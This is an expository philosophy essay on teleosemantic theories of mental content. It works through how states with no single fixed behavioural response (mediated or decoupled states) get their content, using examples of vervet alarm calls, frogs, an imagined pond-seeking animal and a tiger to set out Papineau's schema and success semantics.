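# What an internal state represents when no single behaviour follows from it

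## Content, function and the simple case of one state with one response

Mental content is what a thought, a perception or some other internal state is about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), the thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms forming. A theory of content explains why the thought is about that rather than about the sun shining or pigs flying. Philosophers ask the same question about much simpler states, such as the burst of firing in a frog's brain just before the frog snaps at a fly. They can also ask it about the hidden states of an artificial neural network, which are the patterns of numbers the network computes between its input and its output.

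Many of the best-known answers belong to teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state is about depends on the biological function of the mechanisms that produce or use it. Philosophers developed these theories largely with examples of animals in which one state triggers one type of behaviour. For example, a state in a frog makes it snap, and a monkey's alarm call sends other monkeys up a tree. Where there is such a fixed link between state and behaviour, one can more or less infer the content from the behaviour.

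Most states in a human head have no fixed link to a single response. The belief that it is raining may lead someone to look for an umbrella, stay indoors, or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. That makes it hard to say why the belief is about rain. Going through the simple case step by step is the easiest way to locate the difficulty, because the reasoning there relies on the fixed link at one particular step.

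### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

A written sentence is a set of ink marks that can be true or false. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) starts from this fact and extends it to thoughts, which on any naturalistic view are physical processes in people, almost certainly in their brains. The physical state that carries a content is its vehicle, such as a firing pattern in an animal or an activation vector (a list of numbers) in a network. The content is the thing, property or condition that determines whether the state is correct. Reference is the relation between a representation and what it picks out in the world. A monkey's belief that there is water in the stream refers to the stream, and its content is the condition of there being water in it.

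Vehicles do all the causal work, so, as Shea notes, one could in principle describe every step in a brain from stimulation to movement without mentioning content. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) gives a reason to mention it that matters for everything that follows, which is that content explains success. For example, someone believes that there are lobsters in a certain bay and sets traps there. The mechanics of the brain explain the arm movements, but to explain why the traps come up full, one has to add that the belief was about lobsters in that bay and that it was true.

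Some states must have content without anyone interpreting them. English sentences, roughly speaking, mean what they do because speakers understand them that way. But understanding a sentence is itself a mental state with content, and if every such state needed another to interpret it, the explanation would never end.

A theory of content must also allow for error. The belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on others, and a state that could not be false would not be that belief. A state misrepresents when it occurs without the condition it represents. Natural signs cannot misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of smoke in an unspoiled forest, which means fire only in the sense that where there is smoke, there was a fire. A person, however, can think there is a fire when there is none.

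### Why a state does not simply represent its causes

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. More strictly, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes R. Suppose that Joan has a state that cats usually cause, and that one evening a small fox causes it. We would want to say that Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat, but the proposal rules this out. Cats are not the state's only cause, so the best remaining candidate for its content is "a cat or a small fox is present". That content is true, which means Joan has made no mistake. The content would also expand to include anything else that might fool her, so every error would become a correct representation as it occurred. This is the disjunction problem, and its best-known form comes from a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

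One repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. This excludes foxes, because Joan does not take them for cats in good light and at close range. But it does not exclude other unwanted causes. Even in perfect light, a cat affects Joan through a pattern of light on her retina, and the repair gives no reason to say that her state is about the cat rather than the pattern. It also does not explain why a state that means "cat" in good light should still mean "cat" at dusk, as it must if Joan is wrong when she takes a fox for a cat.

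Treating a state's most reliable cause as its content does not work any better. In Shea's example, a state correlates roughly with predators and much more closely with a certain pattern of shadow on the retina, but the predator is still the more plausible content.

### Function

The causal proposal provides no way to distinguish what a mechanism does from what it is for, a distinction biologists constantly make. One function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function but is malfunctioning. If content depends on function, then a state can fail to perform its function, and being false can be one way of failing.

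Most teleosemanticists understand function in the etiological sense, in which a part's history determines what it is for. In 1991, Karen Neander gave an influential definition of a part's function as whatever earlier parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and so led natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. Hearts are for pumping blood because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce.

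How often an effect occurs has little to do with whether it is a function. As Papineau points out, nearly all sperm die without reaching an egg, but their function is still to fertilise eggs, because that effect kept sperm in existence. The selection does not always have to be genetic, either. No gene has spread by giving people beliefs about the World Series, so teleosemanticists need other sources of function for most human thoughts, and several, including Papineau, appeal to learning.

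Teleosemantics faces an objection because it relies on history. If lightning in a swamp happened to assemble a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person, the duplicate would act just as the person does, but according to the theory its states would have no functions or contents, because it has no history of selection. Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what constitutes representation in the actual world, where there are no such creatures. Readers who find this reply unconvincing can still accept most of what follows, because some rival theories define a mechanism's ends without appealing to history and also identify content with the condition under which behaviour achieves those ends.

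Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book is one of the founding works of teleosemantics, divided the machinery of representation in two. The producer is the mechanism that generates a representation. The consumer is the mechanism that takes the representation as input and does something with it. They may be separate animals: one beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. They may also be parts of the same animal, as with a frog's visual system and the motor system that drives its tongue. (Millikan adds rules that map a whole set of signals onto a set of conditions; a single signal is enough here.)

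### Papineau's schema

Papineau fits these pieces into a schema with four letters. As a procedure for finding the content of a state R, it runs like this:

1. Find the consumer of R, and the behaviour B with which it responds to R.
2. Find the end E that the consumer has the biological purpose of achieving.
3. Ask what condition in the world would ensure that B brings about E. Call it C.
4. R represents C. The producer has the function of producing R when C holds, since that is when R enables the consumer to achieve E.

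C is the success condition of B. When R occurs and C holds, R is true and B succeeds. When R occurs without C, the animal misrepresents its situation and usually wastes its effort. Papineau thinks that the disjunction problem does not arise, because the procedure does not use the causes of R and so does not have to rule any of them out. The regress of interpreters also stops here, because the consumer interprets R by acting on it rather than by having a further thought about it.

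The schema has to exclude some of the conditions that B needs to achieve E. Gravity is one of them, but a frog's visual signal is not about gravity. The usual answer is to admit only conditions specific to R, which excludes gravity because it is there whether R occurs or not. Luck also complicates the schema, because a false belief can lead to success. Suppose that the thirsty monkey sets off for the stream, which has dried up, but comes across a pool on the way and drinks from it. Papineau responds that the belief still did not perform its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

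E needs the most care. Every part of an animal ultimately serves survival and reproduction, so if E were always survival, the contents would be far too general. Papineau borrows Neander's idea of a specific function, which is the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to produce, at the level of analysis where the part first appears as a single unit. The heart's specific function is to pump. It shares the further function of circulating oxygen with the lungs, and if oxygen fails to circulate because the lungs have stopped oxygenating the blood, the heart has still performed its specific function.

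### The vervets

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls to leopards, eagles and snakes. In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) tested whether the calls alone produced different reactions by playing recordings to wild vervets in Kenya with no predator present. Leopard calls made the monkeys run into trees, eagle calls made them look up, and snake calls made them look down.

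Take the eagle call as R. The consumer is the monkey that hears it, and B is looking up. E is survival, or more narrowly not being caught. Looking up helps a monkey to avoid capture when there is an eagle about, so C is the presence of an eagle, and that is what the call represents. (Strictly, looking up would help against any dangerous bird, and the schema by itself does not seem to favour "eagle" over "raptor".)

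The case also shows how little the causes of a call matter to its meaning. Papineau imagines vervets so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. Such caution would be sensible, since a false alarm only makes the listeners glance up, while a missed eagle may kill one of them. On a causal theory the call would come to mean something like "eagle, cloud or aeroplane". On Papineau's theory it still means "eagle" and is usually false, because the calls have only ever helped listeners when there was an eagle. Real infant vervets come close to this. They give eagle alarms to many kinds of bird and even to falling leaves, and under the schema the leaf calls are mistakes as long as listeners respond in the way that suits eagles.

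Real vervets are less consistent than the philosophers' version. When the monkeys were on the ground, snake calls made at least one look down in 14 of 19 trials, but leopard calls sent at least one into a tree in only 8 of 19. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, confirmed that the calls to the three predators are acoustically distinct, but vervets also give similar-sounding calls when fighting one another. Fischer (2020), in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, reports that a statistical classifier matched 98.7 per cent of females' alarm calls to the right predator, but its accuracy fell to 71.4 per cent when the researchers added calls from aggressive encounters.

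Fischer concludes that learning shapes how listeners respond, whereas the calls are largely hard-wired. A vervet already in a tree takes its position into account before it climbs higher or leaves. So "one call, one behaviour" is an idealisation, and it is least accurate for the consumer, here the listener, which is the side Papineau's schema relies on.

### The frog

The frog comes closer to the ideal. Philosophers took the example from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues 1968, a reprint of a 1959 paper). According to the passages in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*, a frog will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm if it moves like one, but will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. The researchers found a group of fibres in the optic nerve that they were tempted to call "bug perceivers". These fibres did not respond when the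 researchers waved a colour photograph of the frog's habitat in front of its eye.

Let R be the signal that prompts the frog to snap in a certain direction, and let B be the snap. If E is catching a flying insect, then C is the presence of a flying insect in that direction, and a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has misrepresented the speck.

Fodor objected that one could equally well describe the frog's visual system as built to respond to small, black, moving things, in which case the frog makes no mistake about the dirt. Papineau first answers that catching dirt never helped a frog, but he goes on to admit that this argument proves too much. Catching an insect never helped a frog either unless the frog swallowed it and nutrients reached its blood. By this reasoning the signal might represent a stomach filler, a source of nutrients or an aid to reproduction. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots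 and Nutritious Things*, calls this the indeterminacy problem, in which a theory allows several contents for a state where science and common sense allow one.

Papineau uses specific functions to settle what the frog's signal represents. The prey-catching system controls the turn of the head and the flick of the tongue, so if the frog catches an insect but cannot swallow it, some other system has failed. The prey-catching system's specific function is therefore to catch insects, and the signal represents a flying insect. In a 2003 paper, Papineau had held that the content of the frog's state was indeterminate, and he changed his mind only after he saw what Neander's notion of specific functions could do. His argument depends on drawing a boundary around the prey-catching system that includes the signal. He defends that boundary by arguing that the signal is needed only to explain how the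 frog catches prey. The larger system that fills the stomach can be explained as catching plus swallowing, without mentioning the signal.

Martinez's review of Neander's 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, sets out the main contrast between theories of what the frog's signal represents. Consumer-based theories derive the content from how the frog uses the signal. Millikan's theory is of this kind, and on it the signal means that there is food here. Papineau's "flying insect" is also a consumer-based content. Producer-based theories derive the content from what the visual system has the function of responding to. Neander's theory is the most developed example. On it the content is "small, dark, moving thing", since a frog's eye is sensitive to size, shade and motion but not to nutritional value. The two approaches disagree about which frogs are in error. If a healthy frog snaps at a pellet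 that someone has flicked past it, the frog has misrepresented the pellet on the consumer-based view, while on the producer-based view it has represented the pellet correctly and was unlucky.

### Where the fixed link does its work

The consumer-based answers about the frog differ over E, that is, over whether the snapping is for catching, for filling the stomach or for nourishment. Each choice of E gives a different C.

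The vervet case is the reverse. All three calls serve the same end, avoiding capture, so E cannot distinguish "leopard" from "eagle" from "snake". Within the schema, the calls differ only in how listeners respond. If vervets had evolved to respond to the eagle call by running into trees, because leopards were nearby often enough when they heard it, then by Papineau's procedure the call would represent leopards, no matter how many eagles had caused it.

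The procedure needs the fixed link because C is by definition the condition that ensures that B achieves E, so step 3 cannot begin until step 1 has supplied a single B. Imagine a frog with the same visual signal but more varied habits. When it is hungry, the signal makes it snap. When something has just attacked it, the signal makes it hide, and at other times it does nothing. Snapping succeeds if there is an insect in front of the frog, and hiding succeeds if there is a danger. Doing nothing has no success condition from which we could work out what the signal represents. The procedure now gives two contents for one state, and on some occasions none, and the four steps provide no reason to choose among these results.

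This problem does not arise for actual frogs because of how they are wired. Papineau cites physiological evidence that one channel of visual information guides a frog's prey-catching, another its avoidance of obstacles and a third its escape from looming threats, and that the information in each is unavailable to the other systems. Damage to the frog's optical system can remove one of these abilities and leave another intact. The prey signal can only lead to a snap. Human beliefs seem to be the opposite case. Shea points out that if beliefs are consumed in a general-purpose way, feeding into whatever reasoning the person happens to be doing, it is unclear how appealing to functions could give each belief its own condition.

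## What it means for behaviour to be mediated, and why this threatens content

A state is mediated when its effect on behaviour depends on other internal states, so that no single behaviour follows from it. The imaginary frog that snaps, hides or sits still in response to the same visual signal has a mediated state, and so does almost anyone who believes something. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) gives the example of a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. Someone with this belief can act on it by going to the closet when they want to keep off the rain. They can also use it to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, in which case they may not move at all.

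A state's effect on behaviour is mediated when a second state, acting between the first state and the movement, can change the outcome. The number of steps between a state and a muscle does not matter. A signal can pass through twenty stages and still have a fixed link to one movement, as long as each stage triggers the next whatever else is going on in the animal. Millikan's honeybees illustrate this. There is evidence that a bee that follows another bee's dance first marks the position of the nectar on an inner map. If the bee only ever uses such marks to fly to the nectar, the mark is tied to the flight as tightly as the dance is.

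### A measure in bits

Information theory can make this definition exact. Rathkopf explains the quantities needed in *What kind of information is brain information?* The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the average uncertainty about its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between two variables, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. It is 0 for two unrelated coins. One can also calculate mutual information for an observer who already knows a third variable.

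Suppose that an animal has a pond either on its left or on its right, and that it is either thirsty or cold. When thirsty it turns towards the water, and when cold it turns away. Four variables describe the situation, each of them 0 or 1:

- S is the side the pond is on (0 for left, 1 for right).
- M is a state of the animal's visual system that copies S, so M = S.
- C is the context, 0 if the animal is thirsty and 1 if it is cold. (This is not the C of Papineau's schema, which was a success condition.)
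- A is the animal's turn (0 for left, 1 for right).

The animal's turn, A, follows the rule A = S XOR C, where S is the pond's location, C is whether the animal is thirsty or cold, and XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Let S and C be independent, with each value equally likely. M then carries 1 bit about the pond, because anyone who knows M knows where the pond is. But M alone carries no information about the turn. When M is 0, the animal goes left if it is thirsty and right if it is cold, and when M is 1 it does the reverse. Since thirst and cold are equally likely, an observer who knows M is as uncertain about the turn as one who doesn't, so I(M;A) = 1 − 1 = 0. If the observer also knows C, M determines the turn and carries 1 bit about it.

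With a fixed link, A = M, the state carries 1 bit about the turn whether or not the observer knows C. So the extra information a state carries about the act once the context is known measures how far the state is mediated. The table compares, in bits, the two arrangements and two intermediate ones.

| Arrangement | M about S | M about A | M about A, once C is known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
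| Fixed link (A = M) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pond (A = S XOR C) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pond, but the animal is cold only one time in ten | 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.47 |
| On-off switch (A = 1 only if M and C are both 1) | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

In the pond case, M affects behaviour despite the 0. If someone flipped M while leaving C alone, the turn would change every time. The 0 means that a researcher who recorded M and the turns, without checking whether the animal was thirsty, would find no relation between them.

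The first column of numbers is not enough to establish that M represents the pond, because, as with Joan's cat, M carries just as much information about the pattern of light on the retina. As Rathkopf points out, such correlations are everywhere in a connected system like the brain. Most published figures for single neurons also belong in this column. Experimenters typically hold the animal in place, present stimuli and record from a perceptual neuron, which is how they arrived at a rate of 133 bits per second for a frog's auditory neuron. Because the animal cannot move, these recordings don't measure what the signal does for its behaviour.

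### Decoupled representations

The philosopher Kim Sterelny called a similar kind of state a decoupled representation in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). According to Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), Sterelny's account starts from detection systems, in which one cue triggers one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when it feels a gust of air. Such systems need few resources, but other animals can exploit them. Some predators imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that approach.

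Evolution can improve on a detection system in two ways. An animal may come to rely on several cues at once, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. Reed warblers, for example, decide whether to throw out a suspected cuckoo's egg by its size, colour and shape, by when it appeared, and by whether they have seen a cuckoo near the nest. An animal may also acquire response breadth, the ability to respond to the same thing in several ways. On Spurrett's reading, decoupled representations arise where an animal has both. These representations track something in the world but, in Sterelny's words, "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors".

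The blog post *Decoupled Representation* (2005) disagrees with a simpler formula it quotes from Sterelny's book, that decoupling is "nothing but very broad-banded response". An animal could choose among many responses without decoupling, by using immediate cues that each call for one response. Another animal could have decoupling with only two options, if it drew on long-term memory and general-purpose information to decide between them. The pond example supports the post's view, because the animal has just two responses but M alone doesn't indicate which one it will make.

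Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, raises a different difficulty for response breadth. A vervet that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or merely become more alert. But perhaps it has separate states for an eagle about to strike, an eagle in the middle distance and an eagle far off, each with a single response. Sterelny answers that the plain representation of a martial eagle would still have no response of its own. Papineau accepts this, but prefers a test on which describing the animal's perceptions more finely could not make the decoupling disappear. On his test, a state is decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motivational states. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree may rest in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry.

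The pond example shows the difference. M and C together always determine the turn, so one could merge them into a single, finer state and restore the fixed link. But C is thirst or cold, and "pond on the left while thirsty" is not a more detailed perception of the pond. If C were the distance to the pond, the merged state would be a perception of where the pond is. Papineau's test therefore picks out the cases in which mediation is hardest to explain away.

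It also gives experimenters something to look for. Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever when a bell rings because pressing brought food. If it has simply linked the bell to the pressing, it will press whether or not it is hungry. If it has also learned what the pressing is good for, it will press only when hungry, and when thirsty it might learn to respond to the same bell by pulling a chain. In the second case, its perception of the bell is decoupled. Papineau thinks rats probably learn in this way, whereas Sterelny suspected that decoupled representations may have appeared only with the great apes. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against Christensen's argument that the most complex control system in Sterelny's account is as old as the nervous system. Estimates this far apart suggest that researchers are using different tests for decoupling.

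### Describing and directing at once

Millikan calls the states at the other extreme pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in *Doctor Dolittle*. She introduces them with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries is directive if it is a shopping list, so when the bag does not match it, the mistake is in the bag. The same list is descriptive if it is an inventory of what is in the bag, and then the mistake is in the list. A pushmi-pullyu representation is directive and descriptive at the same time.

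A hen's food call brings her chicks to the food. If natural selection has kept the call only for this effect, then the call directs the chicks to come and eat, and it also describes the situation, because it can bring them to food only if there is food where the hen is. Millikan insists that this is simpler than a description and a direction joined together. An animal has to combine a purely descriptive state with a goal before either is useful, and that takes practical inference, which the chick doesn't need in order to respond to the call.

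On this account, purely descriptive states are mediated almost by definition, but mediated states are not always purely descriptive, because a pushmi-pullyu state can also have mediated effects. Millikan suggests that human intentions are pushmi-pullyu representations. Someone's intention to catch the nine o'clock train directs them to catch it and also describes their morning. They can use that description to work out whether there is time for breakfast or whom they might meet on the platform.

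Some philosophers doubt that a state with a fixed link represents anything at all. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* calls them chauvinists and their opponents liberals. Chauvinists hold that a representation must be capable of decoupling, and that otherwise it is only one more cause in the chain from stimulus to response. If they are right, teleosemanticists worked out their theory on cases that are not representations, and mediated states are the only cases it should have been about. (Decoupled states need not be about absent things. The work keeps them apart from what the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors calls detached representations, which stand for things that are neither present nor recently encountered.)

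### Active consumers

Patrick Butlin argues that whether something is a representation or a mere cause depends on its consumer. When a person's blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. On Millikan's theory, vasopressin represents that the blood is too concentrated, because it has a producer and a consumer with the right functions. Butlin objects that calling vasopressin a representation adds nothing, since we can explain all that the kidneys do here by saying that high concentration causes the hormone's release and the hormone causes them to retain water.

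Butlin contrasts this with honeybees, which fly to known places when they smell certain flowers in the hive. The flight depends on a memory of where the flowers grow, and learning can change it. The bee can also make the same flight without having smelled anything. An explanation must therefore cover both how the bee flies and how its flights come to match where the flowers are, and what the bee's state represents helps to explain the match. Butlin proposes that a state has an active consumer if the narrowest mechanism sensitive to the state is separate from the narrowest mechanism that generates the behaviour, so that neither is part of the other.

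An active consumer and a mediated state can occur without each other. Some ants always rush towards the source of a chemical alarm signal. The link between signal and behaviour is fixed, but the consumer is active, because the system that moves the ant's legs serves many other purposes and is separate from the one that detects the chemical. Silk trees fold their leaves at night when a chemical acts on channels in the joint at the base of each leaf. Butlin imagines a tree that also makes a second chemical, which sometimes blocks the channels, so that the leaves may fold or stay open at the same level of the first. By the measure in bits, the first chemical is now partly mediated, much like the on-off switch in the table. But the joint is no more active than before, and mediation alone gives us no reason to say that the chemical represents anything.

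Butlin is less sure how to apply the proposal inside the brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex can represent how rewarding various outcomes would be. Other parts of the prefrontal cortex combine this information with information about which actions lead to which outcomes, and so give each action a value. If the activity's effect is what the person finally does, one mechanism chooses the action and another carries it out, and the consumer is active. If its effect is only to produce further values, it is doubtful that there are two separate mechanisms. The general argument against the content of mediated states comes from the same uncertainty about whether to count the next internal state or the eventual behaviour as the effect.

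### The argument from mediation

The argument has two premises:

1. The behaviour that a state has the function of causing fixes what the state represents.
2. A mediated state does not have the function of causing any one behaviour.
3. So a mediated state either has no content or represents only other internal states.

Premise 1 summarises Papineau's schema, and premise 2 is close to Sterelny's definition of decoupling. The option that a state represents only other internal states comes from applying the schema to the state's nearest consumer. In the pond example, that consumer is whatever circuit combines M with C, and it only sets a motor signal. If M's content depends on that circuit's response, M seems to be about the motor signal or the circuit rather than the pond.

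Saying that the circuit interprets M as being about the pond restarts the regress of interpreters if interpreting M means producing another representation, since that representation would need its own interpreter. Papineau stopped the regress with action, and with a fixed link the series does end at once in a definite act. In the pond example it also ends in an act, but the animal's thirst or cold also influences that act, so a left turn could have come from either value of M.

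### Cao's whole organism

In 2012 Rosa Cao argued for a conclusion close to that of the argument from mediation, but from stricter requirements than most teleosemanticists accept. She held that a signal carries semantic information (information with a meaning, not just a correlation) only if its receiver is competent, meaning it can use the signal to gain rewards from its environment. The receiver must also have some flexibility in how it responds.

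Single neurons do badly on competence. A neuron's environment consists of other neurons and the cells that support them, and Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, quote Cao's remark that such a receiver's world would be "claustrophobically small". A signal between two neurons might mean little more than "I'm active!" Cao likens the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Larger groups of neurons have the same problem. Activity in a mammal's sensory areas is usually not enough to cause a movement, because further receivers lie between those areas and the muscles. Cao concludes that the best example of a system that uses semantic information is "not the brain or parts of it, but the whole organism".

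Rathkopf gives a further argument for denying meaning to single neurons, while regarding the overall picture as too simple. Bacteria that signal to one another have interests in the evolutionary sense, because they reproduce and natural selection acts on them. Most neurons do not divide, so they form no lineages of their own. This does little to weaken teleosemantics, however. Hearts do not reproduce either, but they have functions because selection acted on the animals that had them.

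Cao's own argument depends on competence. Flexibility is not a problem for mediated states, because their effects vary so much, but their immediate receivers cannot act in the outside world. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, rejects the requirement that a receiver be an agent of this kind, and points out that Millikan, Shea and Papineau do not impose it either. Even if we accept this requirement, treating the whole organism as the receiver solves only part of the problem. The organism can act, but the animal by the pond still turns left on some occasions and right on others with M unchanged, so premise 2 is unaffected.

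Hutto and Myin agree with Cao about single neurons and extend the claim to all neural activity. On their view, the brain responds to correlations with the world, and these influence what the organism does, but no part of the brain sends or receives content. They have reasons for this view besides mediation, chiefly their objections to classic teleosemantics.

### What makes brains harder than alarm calls

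Artiga is more optimistic, but he thinks that teleosemanticists have a real problem with cognition and divides it into three difficulties.

One difference between alarm calls and signals in the brain is connectivity. An alarm call passes from a single sender to listeners that all play the same role. In the brain, many senders are connected to many receivers, and a neuron may receive anything from one to 100,000 synaptic inputs. Papineau's procedure begins by finding the consumer of a state, but a state in the brain may have thousands of consumers.

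Another is isolation, for which Artiga draws on Cao. Most cognitive mechanisms respond to and affect other internal mechanisms, many steps away from both the senses and the muscles. This is the difficulty behind premise 2, although isolation by itself would be harmless if every link in the long chain were fixed.

Feedback is the remaining difficulty for the simple model, in which information moves one way, from producer to consumer. In the visual system, areas that process an image early also receive signals from later areas, and these may alter how the early areas respond to the orientation of an edge or the brightness of a surface. An area can therefore both produce a signal for another area and consume a signal from it.

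Artiga distinguishes these difficulties from a worry that he thinks philosophers have exaggerated. Peter Godfrey-Smith observed that one could describe any neuron's firing as a signal, as the reception of a signal or as the sending of another one, depending on how one divides up the brain. Artiga replies that neuroscientists regularly argue about such divisions and use evidence to do so. On one view of how people see faces, the occipital face area detects a face and passes its output to the fusiform face area, which identifies whose face it is. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which supports a rival view on which the fusiform area does the first rough sorting. Evidence of this kind can show which mechanism consumes a signal, but not what the signal is about when the consumer responds by sending another signal.

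### Ways out of the argument

Most philosophers' answers reject premise 1, but they object to different parts of it. Producer-based theories such as Neander's reject it completely, so it does not matter to them if a state's effects are varied or absent. Shea's later theory still connects content with behaviour, but with the behaviour of the whole system. On this theory, a state gets its content from its role in the process that explains how the system succeeds at its tasks.

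Artiga and Papineau still hold that consumers fix content, but deny that a consumer's response has to be behaviour. A consumer can instead respond by producing another representation, provided that content can pass back along the chain from the consumers that do act. They therefore also resist the claim that a state whose consumers are all internal represents only internal things.

Success semantics stays closest to the simple case. Its defenders still derive content from behaviour, but they reject the assumption in premise 1 that a single behaviour must determine it. They consider the actions a belief helps to cause in pursuit of many different aims, and look for what makes those actions succeed.

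## Content as what makes action succeed across many aims

A chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with one kind of caterpillar stops eating that kind. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous in the sense that avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Nanay (2012) points out in *Success semantics* that Ramsey meant this to apply only to simple beliefs, not to those that people put into words.

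J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990. His theory, called success semantics, holds that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire, the action the belief and desire would together cause will fulfil that desire. Like Papineau's schema, it derives content from the conditions under which behaviour succeeds, but it doesn't need to start from a single behaviour. Someone who believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet may go there to keep dry, to lend the umbrella to a guest, or to knock a ball out of a tree. These plans have different results, but they all depend on the umbrella being there. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, stress that a truth condition is the condition in the world that stays the same whatever the goal, not the result of an action, which changes with the desire.

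The animal by the pond turns towards the water when thirsty and away from it when cold, so its visual state M carries no information by itself about which way it will turn. When M has the value that occurs with the pond on the left, the animal turns left if it is thirsty, and this gets it to the water only if the pond is on the left. If it is cold, it turns right, and this gets it away from the water only if the pond is on the left. M's content comes from the success condition that these opposite movements share, contrary to the assumption behind the argument from mediation that content has to come from one behaviour.

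### Desires first

Whyte's formula explains what makes a belief true in terms of fulfilling desires. But desires also represent things, so a theory of content has to explain what fulfils them too. Papineau (1993) objects in *Philosophical Naturalism* that defining a desire's object as whatever results from acting on it when one's beliefs are true is like trying to solve one equation with two unknowns. This definition and Whyte's express the same principle, that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them, and one could change the contents of beliefs and desires together without violating it.

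Papineau's solution is to fix the contents of desires first, using functions. He explains the order in Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, where he writes that beliefs "have no effects to call their own". The belief that grass is green isn't for producing any particular result. A desire for ice cream, however, is for getting the person to eat ice cream. The theory therefore has two steps:

1. A desire's content is the effect that it has the function of producing.
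2. A belief's content is whatever has to be the case for the actions that result from it to satisfy the desires behind them.

Suppose someone who wants ice cream goes to the fridge. On this theory, they believe there is ice cream in the fridge, because that is what would make the trip succeed. This holds even if they are forgetful and their beliefs about the fridge usually come from what was in it last week.

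Step 1 must deal with the fact that a desire has many useful effects. The desire for sex, for example, leads to sexual activity, then conception, then children. Papineau again uses Neander's idea of a specific function. If there is sexual activity but no conception, the fault may lie with the reproductive organs rather than the desire, so the desire is for sexual activity. He also explains why evolution would produce desires with such limited aims. Our ancestors usually could not work out how best to reproduce, but they could work out how to find food or keep warm, and doing so tended to help them reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still disagree about whether specific functions give every desire a single content.

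Papineau can also account for beliefs that are useful because they are false, since he connects beliefs to desires rather than to survival. He supposes, without vouching for the psychology, that most people overestimate their social standing and that this makes them more enterprising. The belief then has a biological benefit only when it is false. But it also guides people in pursuing what they want. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 because they believe they are popular will get the money only if they are. Papineau says the belief has two functions, and only the function of guiding action towards satisfying desires determines its content.

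Papineau's theory would apply even to an animal with only innate responses, provided that combinations of drives and sensory states trigger them. The animal by the pond meets this condition, because its thirst and cold determine its aims and M adjusts its movements to the pond.

### One state and three motives

The pond example is easy because the only thing that varies is which side the pond is on. In a more realistic case, each action succeeds only if several conditions hold. For example, a tiger might get into a state W when it sees something glittering in a valley. If it is thirsty, it goes down and drinks. If it is hot, it goes down and lies in the water. If it is hungry, it hides near the water and waits for deer to come and drink. In all three cases it goes through a gorge.

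| Condition | Drinking when thirsty | Bathing when hot | Ambushing deer when hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is water in the valley | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The water is fresh | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| The water is deep enough to lie in | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| There are deer nearby | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| The gorge is passable | Needed | Needed | Needed |
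| Something in the valley is glittering | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

One answer is that W represents everything that any of the three actions needs: a passable gorge and fresh, deep water with deer nearby. Whyte's formula, taken literally, favours this answer, because this combination guarantees success whichever desire the tiger has. But W would then be false whenever the pool was too shallow to lie in, even while the thirsty tiger was drinking from it. W's content would also grow with every new use, so W would be true less often. If the tiger learned to catch fish in the pool, W would become partly about fish, even on days when the tiger only wanted a drink.

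Another answer is that W represents fresh water when the tiger is thirsty and deep water when it is hot. This makes the content depend on the motive. If a tiger saw the pool while it was hungry and went back to drink in the evening, the content of W would have changed, although the tiger had learned nothing new about the valley. We would also lose the simplest explanation of why a single glimpse of the pool is useful for so many purposes, which is that the pool contains water and they all require it.

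That leaves what the three actions have in common. The glitter is not part of this common factor, although it causes W. The freshness of the water would be part of it if the tiger only drank and hunted, but bathing rules it out. The gorge also appears in every column, yet W does not seem to be about the gorge.

To exclude the gorge from W's content, we have to consider the tiger's other beliefs. Suppose that a different state, G, makes the tiger use the gorge, whether it is going to the valley or back to its den. Without G, it reaches the valley along a ridge. When the tiger has W but not G, it can drink, bathe and hunt even if a rockfall has blocked the gorge. When it has G but not W, its actions still succeed only if the gorge is open, but they don't require water in the valley. The open gorge is therefore part of G's content, and the water is part of W's.

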